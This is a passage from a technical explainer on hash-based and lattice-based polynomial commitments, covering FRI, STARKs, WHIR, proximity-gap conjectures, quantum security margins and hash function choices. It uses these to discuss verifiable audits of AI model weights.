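2. The verifier sends the challenge 5. The prover folds f to (1 + 3Y) + 5·(2 + 4Y) = 11 + 23Y, which is 11 + 6Y. It commits to the values of this polynomial at the squares of the old points. At 1, 4, 16 and 13, the values are 0, 1, 5 and 4.
3. The verifier sends the challenge 3. The prover folds again, to 11 + 3·6 = 29, which is 12. This is a constant, so the prover sends it openly.
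4. The verifier picks a random position, say x = 2, and opens f(2) = 15 and f(−2) = 11. Half their sum is 13, the value of the even half. Their difference divided by 2x is 4/4 = 1, the value of the odd half. The verifier computes 13 + 5·1 = 18, which is 1, opens the second list at 2² = 4, and finds the same number.
5. The verifier also opens the second list at −4, which is 13 modulo 17, and finds 4. Half the sum of 1 and 4 is 11, because 2·11 = 22. The difference, −3, divided by 2·4 is 6, because 8·6 = 48. The result is 11 + 3·6, which is 12, the constant the prover sent.

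The verifier never learns f, but it can check the folding because each entry of a folded list depends on only two entries of the previous list. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the polynomial's size. For a list of N entries, Ben-Sasson and colleagues proved that the prover needs fewer than 6N arithmetic operations and the verifier at most 21·log₂N for a single test. With N = 2^25, these limits are about 200 million operations for the prover and 525 for the verifier. The prover's figure excludes all the hashing and the computation of the first list.

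### How FRI catches a cheater

Suppose the prover adds X⁴ to f and claims that the result has degree at most 3. Folding it honestly with the same challenges gives 11 + 6Y + Y² and then 12 + Z, which is not constant. It equals 13 at Z = 1 and 11 at Z = 16, the two remaining points, but the prover can send only one number. If it sends 13, a test that starts at x = 2 ends at 11, and the verifier rejects. This happens for four of the eight starting positions, including x = 2.

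The prover could instead lie one round earlier and commit to the values of 7 + 11Y in the second list. This line agrees with 11 + 6Y + Y² at two of the four points. Folding the line honestly gives a constant, so the last check always passes. But the check between the first and second lists fails at the other two points, so a test again catches the lie from half of the starting positions. With either lie, k independent tests all miss it with probability 2^−k. The number of tests a real system needs is less obvious, since it depends partly on unproven conjectures about Reed–Solomon codes.

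A cheating prover can benefit from a lucky challenge. If it had added X⁴ + 3X⁵, folding with a challenge α would leave the extra term (1 + 3α)Y², which disappears when α = 11. Because the prover commits before seeing the challenge, the chance of this is 1 in 17 here and negligible in a large field.

FRI does not prove that every entry is correct, and most tests would miss a single wrong one. This is harmless because codewords differ in at least five positions, so a list with one or two wrong entries is still closer to one codeword than to any other and counts as a commitment to that codeword's polynomial. Boneh's *FRI and Proximity Proofs* states that the verifier accepts codewords, very probably rejects lists far from every codeword, and may do either in between. Some systems tolerate so many errors that several polynomials could be near the same list. In these systems, the verifier asks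 the prover for the polynomial's value at a random point outside the list, where different candidates are very unlikely to agree. Haböck (2022) explains how this method, called DEEP, works with FRI.

### From a degree test to a polynomial commitment

To prove a value, the prover divides polynomials as in KZG. In the example, f(3) = 142, which is 6 modulo 17, so X − 3 divides f(X) − 6 without remainder. The quotient is q = 13 + 15X + 4X². In the version that the textbook chapter *Hash-Based Commitments and FRI* presents, the prover commits to the values of q at the same eight points and runs FRI on them. At each position x that the verifier opens, it also checks that

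f(x) − 6 = (x − 3)·q(x).

At x = 2, the left side is 15 − 6 = 9. The right side is (−1)·8, which is also 9.

Now suppose the prover falsely claims that f(3) is 7. For any polynomial q of degree at most 3 that it commits to, f(X) − 7 and (X − 3)·q(X) are different polynomials, because at X = 3 the first is −1 and the second is 0. Both have degree at most 4, so they agree at no more than four of the eight positions, and each check catches the false claim at least half the time. KZG tests the same equation at the single point τ, so τ must stay secret. In the hash-based proof, the positions can be public because the prover commits to its answers at all of them before the verifier chooses which to check.

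Each entry that the verifier opens leaks information, because it gives an equation about the coefficients, and four of these would reveal all of f. To keep weights secret, the prover must mix in at least as many random coefficients as there are opened entries, and add a random string to each entry before hashing it so that nobody can test guesses against the tree. Designers often leave this step to others. The online catalogue *mle pcs*, which warns that its tables may contain errors, marks only one of its eleven hash-based commitments, DeepFold, as including zero knowledge.

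### STARKs

*Scalable, transparent, and post-quantum secure computational integrity* (Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues, 2018) used FRI to build STARKs (scalable transparent arguments of knowledge). "Transparent" again means that the setup involves no secrets. "Scalable" means that the prover's work grows only slightly faster than the computation, while the verifier's grows far more slowly. In one demonstration, a proof about a DNA database was shorter than the database, and verifying it took less time than reading the data would have.

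A STARK starts from the execution trace, the list of a program's intermediate results. Consider a program that starts with 3 and squares it three times modulo 17. Its trace is 3, 9, 13, 16. A worked example in LambdaClass' *Diving DEEP FRI in the STARK world* gives the polynomial that takes these values at 1, 13, 16 and 4:

t(X) = 6 + 16X + 2X² + 13X³.

The four points are successive powers of 13, so moving to the next step of the program means multiplying X by 13. The rule that each number is the square of the one before becomes t(13X) = t(X)² at X = 1, 13 and 16. This holds exactly when (X − 1)(X − 13)(X − 16) divides t(13X) − t(X)² without remainder. If X − 1 also divides t(X) − 3 without remainder, the program started with 3.

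The prover commits to the values of t on a longer list of points, uses random factors to combine the quotients, and runs FRI on the result. If a step of the program is wrong, the division leaves a remainder, so the resulting list is far from every codeword.

*Scalable Zero Knowledge with no Trusted Setup*, a later version of the STARK paper, states that its interactive protocol assumes only collision-resistant hashing, but the known security arguments against quantum provers need a collapsing hash function. The paper's software used a field of only 2^64 elements and still had an error probability of 2^−128. For general step-by-step computations, its prover was at least ten times faster than earlier zero-knowledge provers.

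### Ligero, Brakedown, BaseFold and Binius

Ligero, from 2017, avoids folding by arranging the coefficients in a square. In the example, the rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4), because f(X) = (1 + 2X) + X²·(3 + 4X). The prover encodes each row as a separate codeword and commits to the columns of the resulting table. To prove the value of f(3), it sends the first row plus 3² times the second, which is (28, 38), or (11, 4). The verifier evaluates this row at 3 and gets 11 + 4·3 = 23, which is 6. It then opens a random column, such as the one for x = 2, which contains 5 and 11. Combining these entries the same way gives 5 + 9·11 = 104, and evaluating the prover's row at 2 gives 11 + 4·2 = 19. Both are 2, so the check passes. A similar check with a random combination of the rows shows that they are close to codewords.

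This takes little work from the prover but makes the proofs large. For 2^24 coefficients, the row has 4,096 entries, and so does every column the verifier opens. Brakedown, from 2021, keeps the square but replaces the Reed–Solomon code with one that needs only a constant amount of work per coefficient and works over any sufficiently large field. This code is weaker. In the configuration that Hungry Cats Studio's *Benchmarking multilinear Polynomial Commitment Schemes* tested, two codewords may differ in as few as 4% of their positions, so the verifier has to open more columns to notice a difference, which makes the proofs even larger.

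*BaseFold* (Zeilberger, Chen and Fisch, 2023) adapts FRI to work with sum-check. Sum-check leaves the prover to open a polynomial in many variables, and BaseFold is a commitment scheme for such polynomials. Each fold replaces one variable with a challenge, as each round of sum-check does. In the FRI example, folding with 5 and 3 ended at the constant 12, which is also the value of 1 + 2a + 3b + 4ab at a = 5 and b = 3 (1 + 10 + 9 + 60 = 80, which reduces to 12 in the example's field). BaseFold runs the folding and sum-check side by side with the same challenges, so the last constant of the folding is the value that sum-check needs, and no quotient is necessary. It also extends the folding to other codes, which lets developers use almost any field. *Sable* uses BaseFold, and Succinct's *slop-basefold 6.0.0* lists configurations for SP1, the company's deployed proof system.

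Avoiding quotients matters most for Binius, the commitment scheme for binary fields. A single bit fits in a field with two elements, but challenges must come from a much larger field to be unpredictable. Dividing by X − z, where z is such a challenge, turns every one-bit entry into an element of the large field, which takes perhaps 128 times as much space. *Polylogarithmic Proofs for Multilinears over Binary Towers* calls this embedding overhead and avoids it by using FRI the way BaseFold does. The saving is greatest for computations on individual bits, such as hashing.

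### WHIR and newer designs

In FRI, the list and the polynomial shrink at the same pace, so the rate stays constant and a query in the last round is no more likely to expose a false list than one in the first. *STIR*, by Arnon, Chiesa and colleagues, lowers the rate each round. The prover might cut the number of coefficients to a sixteenth but only halve the length of the list, so a rate of 1/2 falls to 1/16 and then to 1/128. At such low rates, a false list differs from any valid one at nearly every position, so later rounds need only a few queries. *WHIR* (2024), by the same four authors, combines this with BaseFold's use of sum-check, so it can replace either FRI or BaseFold.

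For a polynomial with 2^24 coefficients at 128 bits of security, the WHIR paper reports proof sizes of 306 KiB for FRI and 157 KiB for WHIR. Verification takes 3.9 milliseconds for FRI and 1.0 for WHIR, while proving takes 28 seconds for FRI and 34 for WHIR on one processor thread. These WHIR figures assume an optimistic conjecture. *SoK: Hash-Based Polynomial Commitments and Low-Degree Tests* (Skatharoudis, 2026) reports that researchers disproved the conjecture's strongest form in late 2025.

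Many designs from 2025 and 2026 try to combine Brakedown's fast prover with short proofs. They often use code switching, in which the prover commits with a code that is fast to compute, then proves that the data matches a second, smaller codeword from a code that allows shorter proofs. *Quasar* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports commitments 14 to 21 times faster than BaseFold's and 2 to 6 times faster than Brakedown's, with smaller proofs than Brakedown's. Cong, Yuen and Yiu (2026) repeat the switch with ever shorter codes in *SwitchFold*, which they tested on 2^30 coefficients, about the number of weights in a small language model. Its fastest version produced proofs in less than half the time taken by TensorSwitch, a 2025 scheme that also works with any linear code. *mle pcs* describes Bolt (2026), whose encoding step needs only about three additions per coefficient.

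Another consideration for an auditor, besides speed, is that outsiders have had little time to examine these schemes. Orion, a code-switching system from 2022, had a soundness flaw that two cryptographers repaired in 2024.

### Size and speed against KZG

The WHIR paper measured several commitments on polynomials with 2^24 (about 17 million) coefficients. The table shows its results at 128 bits of security, with KZG on the curve BLS12-381 and WHIR at rate 1/2. The proved setting needs no conjecture. The Johnson-bound setting tolerates more errors in the list, but in 2024 it still rested on an unproven assumption. The recent disproofs do not affect that assumption.

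| Scheme | Opening proof | Verification | Commit and open, 1 thread | Commit and open, 32 threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KZG | 48 bytes | 3.7 ms | not measured | not measured |
| WHIR, proved | 621 KiB | 4.8 ms | 49 s | 4.0 s |
| WHIR, Johnson bound | 299 KiB | 2.5 ms | 50 s | 4.1 s |

Verification takes about as long with WHIR as with KZG. Older hash-based schemes are much slower to verify. Ligero took 750 milliseconds and Brakedown 3,680. But WHIR's proof in the proved setting is about 13,000 times as long as KZG's, which is a serious drawback on a blockchain, where users pay for every byte. The size is no obstacle for an auditor who challenges 60 decisions, since the download would be about 36 MiB if each proof contained one such opening.

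WHIR's proofs also grow slowly. For a polynomial with 2^30 coefficients, 64 times as many, the proof in the proved setting is 848 KiB, verification takes 6.6 milliseconds, and committing and opening take about four minutes on 32 threads. KZG would need 48 GiB of public setup points for this polynomial, while WHIR needs none. However, WHIR's prover needs a lot of memory. At rate 1/16, which makes proofs smaller but lists longer, the 2^30 test ran out of memory on a machine with 768 GiB.

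Counting operations gives a rough comparison of the provers. A KZG commitment to 2^24 full-size coefficients takes roughly 13 curve-point additions per coefficient, each requiring about ten multiplications of 381-bit numbers. Computing the codeword for WHIR takes about 25 multiplications of 64-bit numbers per coefficient. WHIR needs less arithmetic by this count, but the count leaves out hashing, sum-check and moving data through memory, which take up much of a hash-based prover's time. KZG also needs less computation when the coefficients are small, as a model's rounded weights are, so Hungry Cats Studio tested a separate version of KZG for numbers below 60 bits. However, the quotient in a KZG opening still has full-size coefficients.

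### Why hash-based commitments cannot be added

Unlike the sum of two KZG commitments, the sum of two Merkle roots is meaningless, because a hash function doesn't preserve algebraic relations between its inputs.

Commitments that preserve addition are hard to make quantum-safe. If such a commitment is shorter than the data, some non-zero list of numbers must have a commitment of zero, and adding that list to the data leaves the commitment unchanged. Shor's algorithm can find such a list for KZG, and a general form of the algorithm can do the same for any such additive commitment. An additive commitment can be quantum-safe only if it rules out those lists, for instance by accepting only small numbers, as lattice-based commitments do.

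The roots cannot be added, so to test f + γg for a random γ, the verifier opens the same positions in both trees and combines the values itself. Each additional tree therefore adds a set of Merkle paths to the proof, which takes up to 80 kilobytes with 100 positions and lists of 2^25 entries. Provers reduce the number of paths by storing the values of several polynomials in the same leaf, which works only if they commit to those polynomials at the same time. *Sable* shortens the paths by sending the 128 hashes seven levels below the root instead of the root.

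The loss is greater for folding schemes such as Nova, which merge the equations for many repeated steps into one set and prove only that set. This differs from FRI's folding, which acts on a polynomial. With elliptic curves, the verifier merges two commitments by multiplying one point by a random number and adding the other. With hashes, the prover must make a new commitment to the merged list, and the verifier must open positions in the old and new lists to check that they match. *FICS and FACS*, a 2025 paper in the *mle pcs* catalogue, uses code switching to make this merging more efficient.

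Updating a model's commitment also takes more computation in a hash-based scheme than in KZG. If a company adjusts a few weights, it can update a KZG commitment by adding a few elliptic-curve points. In a hash-based scheme, changing one coefficient alters nearly every entry of the Reed–Solomon codeword, so the company has to rebuild the whole Merkle tree.

An auditor cannot merge many hash-based proofs into one check, as they can with KZG openings. The auditor has to check each proof separately, or the company has to combine them by recursion. The recursive proof then has to cover the verification of each original proof, which is largely hashing. WHIR's verifier computes about 10,000 hashes for 2^24 coefficients in the proved setting. Ben-Sasson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that proving a single SHA-2 hash takes a codeword of about 2^19 entries, compared with 2^12 for a hash built from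 the AES cipher. Developers therefore often use hash functions designed for proof systems, such as Poseidon, which need far fewer equations than SHA-2 but have had less scrutiny.

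## How many bits of security do hash-based proofs deliver?

Designers of hash-based proofs usually aim for 128 bits of security, but in many deployed systems only some of those bits are proven. The rest depend on conjectures about Reed–Solomon codes, and researchers disproved the strongest of these conjectures in late 2025. The guarantee against quantum attackers is even lower and also depends on the hash function.

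### Counting the queries

In FRI, each query opens a random position in the prover's list and follows it through the folded lists. Suppose the list differs from every codeword in at least a share γ of its positions. A query then misses the problem with probability at most 1 − γ, and t independent queries all miss it with probability at most (1 − γ)^t. For 128 bits, this has to be at most 2^−128, so

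t = 128 / log₂(1/(1 − γ)).

The designer must choose γ. A larger γ means fewer queries, but the security argument must then cover lists with many wrong entries. There are three natural limits on γ, which depend on the code's rate ρ. Any two codewords differ in at least about a fraction 1 − ρ of their positions. Up to half that distance, the unique-decoding limit, a list can be close to only one codeword. Up to 1 − √ρ, the Johnson bound, it can be close to only a few. Beyond 1 − ρ, known as capacity, the number of nearby codewords becomes very large.

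| Limit at rate 1/4 | γ | Bits per query | Queries for 128 bits | Merkle hashes in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique decoding | 3/8 | 0.68 | 189 | 1.96 MB |
| Johnson bound | 1/2 | 1 | 128 | 1.33 MB |
| Capacity | 3/4 | 2 | 64 | 0.66 MB |

The last column assumes a polynomial with 2^24 coefficients, whose list has 2^26 entries. If each leaf of a Merkle tree holds the two entries that a fold combines, one query needs 25 hashes from the first tree, 24 from the next, and so on down to 2. The total is 324 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 10.4 kilobytes per query. Real systems have smaller proofs because they fold several times between commitments and send shared hashes only once. The number of queries still largely determines the size.

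No security argument could justify fewer than 64 queries at this rate. For any list, a cheater can find a polynomial of the permitted degree that matches it in a quarter of the positions. The verifier accepts if all 64 queries land in those positions, which happens with probability (1/4)^64 = 2^−128.

A designer can shorten proofs without relying on a conjecture by lowering the rate. At rate 1/16, the Johnson bound gives two bits per query, so 64 queries are enough, but the prover's list is four times as long.

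### Lucky challenges

The security level depends on the chance of a lucky challenge as well as the query count. As the small example modulo 17 showed, a lucky challenge can fold a bad list into a valid one, and the queries can't catch the prover after that.

Theorems on "proximity gaps" limit the number of lucky challenges. Two lists *f* and *g* of length *n*, such as the even and odd halves in FRI, have *q* combinations *f* + *z*·*g*, one for each element *z* of the field. If at least *a* of these combinations are within distance *γ* of a codeword, a proximity-gap theorem guarantees that *f* and *g* are both close to codewords and match them in the same positions. The number of lucky challenges for a bad pair is therefore less than *a*, and the prover's chance of getting one is below *a*/*q*.

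Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025), in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, reduced the known value of a near the Johnson bound from the order of n² to the order of n. For a list of 2^20 entries, this saves roughly 20 bits. But their formula contains a factor that grows quickly as γ approaches the bound, so choosing a larger γ reduces the number of queries needed but gives a cheating prover a better chance of getting a favorable random challenge. The next table applies their results to rate 1/4, with 2^20 entries and a field of 2^124 elements, which is close to what some systems use.

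| γ | Queries for 128 bits | Bits of security against a lucky challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 (unique decoding) | 189 | 105 |
| 0.417 | 165 | 92 |
| 0.4875 | 133 | 80 |

The cheater needs only one of the two kinds of luck, so the weaker figure determines the security of the whole proof. The field is too small for any number of queries to raise this system's proven security to 128 bits. Reaching 128 bits with 165 queries would require a field of about 2^160 elements.

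### The conjectures and their refutations

Designers who wanted to use 64 queries assumed that proximity gaps extend all the way to capacity and that the number of lucky challenges grows only polynomially in n. Their evidence was that nobody had found a better attack than hoping for favourable queries. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026), deployed systems target 128 bits, and "that guarantee holds in full only if the conjectures do".

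In November 2025, several groups published results against these conjectures. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* counts six related papers within a week. Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen disproved a version in which the number of lucky challenges also stays polynomial as γ approaches capacity. Crites and Stewart's *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (2025) disproved three conjectures, including the one behind WHIR's most optimistic figures. It proposed replacing capacity with a slightly lower limit that depends on the field's size. At rate 1/4 in a field of 2^124 elements, this limit is about 0.743 instead of 0.75, which would raise the number of queries from 64 to 66.

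Ben-Sasson and colleagues found failures much further from capacity. In one example, with a rate of 1/16 and a field of slightly fewer than n² elements, they constructed lists f and g for which almost every challenge brings the combination within the Johnson distance of 3/4, although the pair itself is at a distance of at least 7/8. The construction uses fields of characteristic 2, the binary fields on which Binius relies. It works over larger fields only at lower rates. A field of n⁶ elements, such as 2^120 with n = 2^20, would require a rate of 1/256.

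### What mathematicians proved in 2026

By then the Ethereum Foundation had announced a $1 million prize for settling these questions. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the problems, which concern how far security extends for codes of rate 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, given a target error such as 2^−128. In Brave New Coin's *Ethereum shifts focus from speed to security with new 2026 deadline*, George Kadianakis of the Foundation explained its interest by saying that provers had become fast enough and "the new question is whether they can prove soundly enough".

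In August 2026, the Foundation also opened a public contest, better.codes, in which people direct AI agents at one such problem and the proof checker Lean verifies every submission. One participant proved that a particular code of rate 1/2 and length 2^18 has short lists of nearby codewords up to 76,790 errors, compared with a Johnson bound of about 76,780. The gain of about ten errors makes no practical difference, but Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues (2026) knew of no earlier result beyond the Johnson bound for a specific code. With help from an AI model, they developed the idea into a general method in *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity*.

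The older method, which Venkatesan Guruswami and Madhu Sudan published in 1999, shows where the Johnson bound comes from. Suppose a polynomial f with k coefficients agrees with a list at A of its n positions. The decoder looks for a non-zero polynomial Q(X, Y) with a root of multiplicity m at each of the n points (x, y) in the list, which imposes about nm²/2 conditions. It also keeps the degree of Q(X, f(X)) below mA, which leaves about m²A²/(2k) free coefficients. If the coefficients outnumber the conditions, such a Q exists. Q(X, f(X)) then has at least mA roots, counted with multiplicity, but its degree is below mA, so it must be zero. Hence Y − f(X) divides Q, and the decoder can find f by factoring Q. The coefficients outnumber the conditions if A² > nk, or A/n > √ρ, which is the Johnson bound. At rate ρ = 1/4, f has to match more than half of the list.

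Brakensiek and colleagues give Q extra variables for the derivatives of f. The decoder doesn't receive these derivatives, but Taylor's formula relates them to the value it does receive, which reduces the number of conditions. With enough derivatives, agreement only slightly above k is enough, so the method works almost up to capacity.

Jeronimo (2026) soon extended the technique to proximity gaps, again with AI assistance, in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*. For any fixed distance short of capacity and any sufficiently long list over a prime field, the number of lucky challenges is at most n^C, where C depends on that distance. In October, Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026) published simpler proofs of both results in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*.

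These theorems do not contradict the 2025 refutations. They require a field whose characteristic exceeds the polynomial's degree, which excludes the binary fields in Ben-Sasson and colleagues' counterexamples. They also hold at a fixed distance from capacity, while other counterexamples approach capacity as the list grows.

They also do not allow designers to use about 64 queries with a proven guarantee, because Jeronimo gives no usable value for C or for the minimum length. If C were 10, a list of 2^20 entries would require a field of 2^328 elements for 128 bits. The theorem also does not establish the largest safe distance, which is the subject of the prize problems. In practice, therefore, the Johnson bound was still the limit for proven parameters in December 2026.

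Work on the range below that bound continues. In *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps*, Chiesa and Weissenberg (2026) studied another way of combining lists at random and showed that its error can fall below the order of n/q for long lists, but only if the guarantee is weakened by one position of agreement.

### A smaller margin is not an attack

A system with 64 queries at rate 1/4 has about 128 bits of security if the conjecture it relies on holds approximately, and at most 64 proven bits. If the conjecture fails, that does not give anyone a way to forge the system's proofs. The podcast Zero Knowledge describes the new results as slightly degrading conjectural security.

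To do better than hoping for favourable queries, an attacker would need a list unusually close to a huge number of codewords of the actual code. Ben-Sasson and colleagues show how such a list would help in a simplified protocol, where the verifier picks a random point and a random value, and the prover must claim that its polynomial takes that value at that point. If the list is within distance γ of at least q codewords, one of them fits the random claim with probability at least 1/(2n). The prover then passes the verifier's t queries with probability (1 − γ)^t.

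With n = 2^20 and 64 queries, such a list at distance 0.7 would give the attacker a success chance of about 2^−132, which is lower than the simple strategy's 2^−128. At distance 0.6, the chance would be about 2^−106. The damage therefore depends on how far from capacity such lists exist. According to Jeronimo, the known counterexamples for prime fields with the evaluation points that practical systems use lie in a narrow window just below capacity.

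For an AI audit, the cautious choice is to use only proven parameters, since an auditor can easily accept larger proofs.

### What a quantum attacker gains

All of these figures describe an ordinary attacker. When Chiesa, Manohar and Spooner proved in 2019 that hash-based proofs are sound in the quantum random oracle model, they also gave an explicit bound. Let ε be the largest error in any round of the underlying protocol, λ the length of the hash in bits, and t the number of times the attacker evaluates the hash function. Up to constant factors, the probability of a successful forgery is at most

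tε + t²/2^λ for an ordinary attacker, and t²ε + t³/2^λ for a quantum attacker.

The Fiat–Shamir transform lets a prover search privately for favourable challenges, and the terms with ε describe this search. An ordinary computer needs about 1/ε attempts, while Grover's algorithm needs about √(1/ε).

The other terms describe a search for hash collisions, which takes an ordinary computer about 2^(λ/2) hashes. Ivezic (2026) notes in *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* that a quantum algorithm by Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp needs only about 2^(λ/3), but also needs a lot of quantum memory. For a 256-bit hash, it would need a table of about 2^85 hash values that it could query in superposition.

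A system with ε = 2^−128 and a 256-bit hash has 128 bits of security against a classical attacker, because both terms reach 1 at t = 2^128. For a quantum attacker, t²ε reaches 1 at t = 2^64, and t³/2^256 reaches 1 at about t = 2^85. The guarantee therefore falls to 64 bits, limited by the search for challenges.

To guarantee 128 bits of security against a quantum attacker, the designer needs ε = 2^−256 and a 384-bit hash. At the Johnson bound and rate 1/4, this means 256 queries instead of 128, with hashes one and a half times as long, so the Merkle data triples from 1.33 to about 4 megabytes. The field also has to grow well beyond 2^256 elements to keep challenges that let a false proof pass rare enough.

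Sixty-four bits of security against Grover's algorithm are much harder to break than 64 bits against an ordinary computer, because the algorithm's steps have to run one after another. Babbush and colleagues assume 15 microseconds per gate in their attack on elliptic curves. At that speed, 2^64 steps of one gate each would take about 9 million years, and computing a hash takes thousands of gates. Splitting the search among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster. A system with a proven error of 2^−92, like the one in the table above, is guaranteed to be secure only up to about 2^46 steps. These would take 33 years at one gate each and tens of thousands of years at a realistic number of gates. The attacker would also need a strategy that achieves the error the theorem allows.

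If the auditor sends the challenges live, the company gets only one attempt at each, so its chance of cheating successfully is ε, with or without a quantum computer.

### Which hash function?

The bounds assume that the hash function itself has no weakness. Many systems use Poseidon, which Lorenzo Grassi, Dmitry Khovratovich and colleagues published in 2019, because it consists of additions and multiplications in the same prime field as the proof. Proving one Poseidon hash can take a few hundred equations, while proving a SHA-2 hash can take tens of thousands, because SHA-2 requires the prover to split every number into bits. The difference matters mainly for recursion.

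The Ethereum Foundation planned to make Poseidon a central part of its quantum-safe design and in November 2024 started a programme to test it. The Foundation offered cryptographers up to about $1.36 million in prizes and grants to attack weakened versions. According to Ivezic, they solved several challenges, and in April 2026 a claimed partial collision in a full-strength version earned $32,000. Nobody has published a practical break of the recommended parameters, but the programme found problems in Poseidon2, a faster successor, that might require extra rounds. Researchers also disagreed about how much work an attack on the full function would take.

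On 13 August 2026, the Foundation's Justin Drake said that it was abandoning Poseidon as a hash function for Ethereum's base layer. The main reason was that provers had improved. Flock, a June 2026 proof system over binary fields, works directly on bits, so proving standard hash functions no longer takes as much computation. On one laptop core, it proves 42,100 SHA-256 computations per second, or 30,700 runs of Keccak, the function behind SHA-3. Its developers do not yet recommend it for production.

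In November, the Foundation's researchers recommended Keccak-256. Danga (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* that they wanted "the largest public body of cryptanalysis" and a wide security margin. BLAKE3, which dates from 2020, was faster to prove, at about 2.2 million operations per second compared with more than 500,000 for Keccak. The researchers rejected it because cryptographers had studied it less and it has only seven rounds. Keccak-256 has a 256-bit output, so its collision resistance against a quantum attacker with enough memory would be about 85 bits.

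If an auditor checks each proof directly, the AI company does not need recursion, so it can use SHA-2 or SHA-3 for its Merkle trees without having to prove any hashing.

### When the circuit can compute the hash

All of these figures treat the hash function as a random oracle, so they do not account for one weakness. The known failures of that model had seemed contrived until 2025, when Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a standard proof system built on GKR is also affected. Their attack needs no quantum computer.

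The attack uses a circuit that computes the Fiat–Shamir hash itself and so works out the verifier's challenge in advance. Suppose we work modulo 17 and the prover claims that a circuit's two outputs are both 0. GKR draws a line through the claimed outputs, placed at positions 0 and 1, and checks the line's value at a random position, say 4. A malicious circuit computes this position in advance and outputs 4 and 3 instead. The line through these values is 4 − k, which is 0 at k = 4, just like the line through the claimed outputs. The rest of the protocol then confirms that the line through the real outputs is 0 at position 4, which is true, so the verifier accepts the false outputs.

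The three cryptographers also showed that for any circuit and any desired output, an attacker can build a second circuit that computes the same results on every input, and then "prove" that the second circuit produced the desired output. An auditor therefore cannot detect the trick by running the second circuit on test inputs.

Proposed repairs try to prevent the circuit from computing its own challenges in advance. A designer can choose a hash function that takes more sequential steps than the circuit has layers, or reject circuits that contain the hash function. Both rules complicate recursion, because the outer circuit has to compute the inner proof's hashes.

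An ordinary neural network does not compute cryptographic hashes, so an honest company's proofs are unaffected. The danger arises if a company that wants to cheat also supplies the circuit. The auditor can guard against this by generating the circuit from the model's published architecture. Secret weights might still let the company cheat, because a large enough network could in principle have weights that make it compute a hash, though nobody is known to have built one for this purpose.

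## Can lattice-based proofs replace KZG?

Lattice-based commitments can be added together, like KZG commitments, and their opening proofs are much shorter than hash-based ones. They are secure only if short vectors in a lattice are hard to find. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that weakens this assumption for the type of lattice most practical proofs use, but it is far too slow to threaten the encryption standards built on such lattices.

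### Ajtai's commitment

The simplest lattice-based commitment uses a function that Miklós Ajtai published in 1996. The setup is a random public matrix A with entries modulo a number q. To commit to a list s of small numbers, the prover publishes

t = As modulo q.

Suppose q = 17, A is the single row (2, 5, 9, 13), and every entry of s must be 0 or 1. The commitment to s = (1, 0, 1, 1) is 2 + 9 + 13 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17.

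This example is too small to be binding, because (1, 1, 0, 0) also gives 7. The difference between the two openings is (0, −1, 1, 1), which A maps to −5 + 9 + 13 = 17, or 0 modulo 17. In general, if As = t and As′ = t, then A(s − s′) = 0. If the entries of s and s′ lie between −B and B, those of s − s′ lie between −2B and 2B. Anyone who can open a commitment in two ways can therefore solve the short integer solution problem (SIS), which is to find a non-zero vector with small entries that A maps to zero.

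The vectors that A sends to zero form a lattice, a regular grid of points that includes the sum and difference of any two of its points. Long vectors in it, such as (17, 0, 0, 0), are easy to find. Shor's algorithm can find vectors in this lattice but not short ones, so it doesn't help with SIS. When A has hundreds of rows, the best practical attacks take exponential time. Ajtai also proved that an efficient method for solving SIS with random matrices would find fairly short vectors in every lattice of a related size, so random matrices are not an unusually easy case.

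The commitment As is deterministic, so an auditor could test guesses about the weights against it. *Lattice-based extended withdrawability* (2026) uses a version that hides the message x by publishing Āρ + Encode(x), where Ā is a random matrix, ρ is a random short vector and Encode turns x into a short vector. Two different openings of the same commitment again give a solution to SIS, but for the matrix that joins Ā to the identity matrix.

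For a long list of weights w, the company can publish A₁w + A₂ρ. If ρ is long enough, A₂ρ is almost uniformly random and hides the weights even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. With a shorter ρ, hiding depends on the hardness of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding s from A and As + e, where e is a list of small random errors. The longer ρ is the safer choice for a company whose proofs may be archived for decades.

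### Folding a model's layers into one proof

Since As + Au = A(s + u), anyone can add two Ajtai commitments to get a commitment to the sum of their vectors. Let u = (0, 1, 0, 1), whose commitment is 5 + 13 = 18, or 1 modulo 17. If the auditor picks the challenge 3, the prover computes s + 3u = (1, 3, 1, 4), and the auditor combines the commitments to get 7 + 3·1 = 10. The new vector has the same commitment, because 2 + 15 + 9 + 52 = 78, which is 10 modulo 17.

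A language model has dozens of layers that do the same calculation with different numbers. A folding scheme handles the layers one at a time. The prover commits to a layer's weights and intermediate results, and a sum-check reduces the layer's equations to claims about a few values of the committed data. These claims are linear, so the prover can use a random challenge to merge them with the claims from earlier layers. At the end, the prover proves only one merged claim about one merged vector, and it never has to hold the whole model's data in memory.

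*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes Collapse, a folding scheme of this kind for neural networks. Each layer's sum-check has the same form, so the layers can share much of the verification work. The scheme is secure only if its commitment is binding.

Lattice commitments are as easy to update as KZG commitments. If the company changes some weights by small amounts Δ, it can add AΔ to the old commitment.

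### Why the prover must show that its vectors are short

The merged vector (1, 3, 1, 4) has larger entries than s and u. After enough merges, the entries could become so large that a second opening would be easy to find, and the commitment would no longer be binding.

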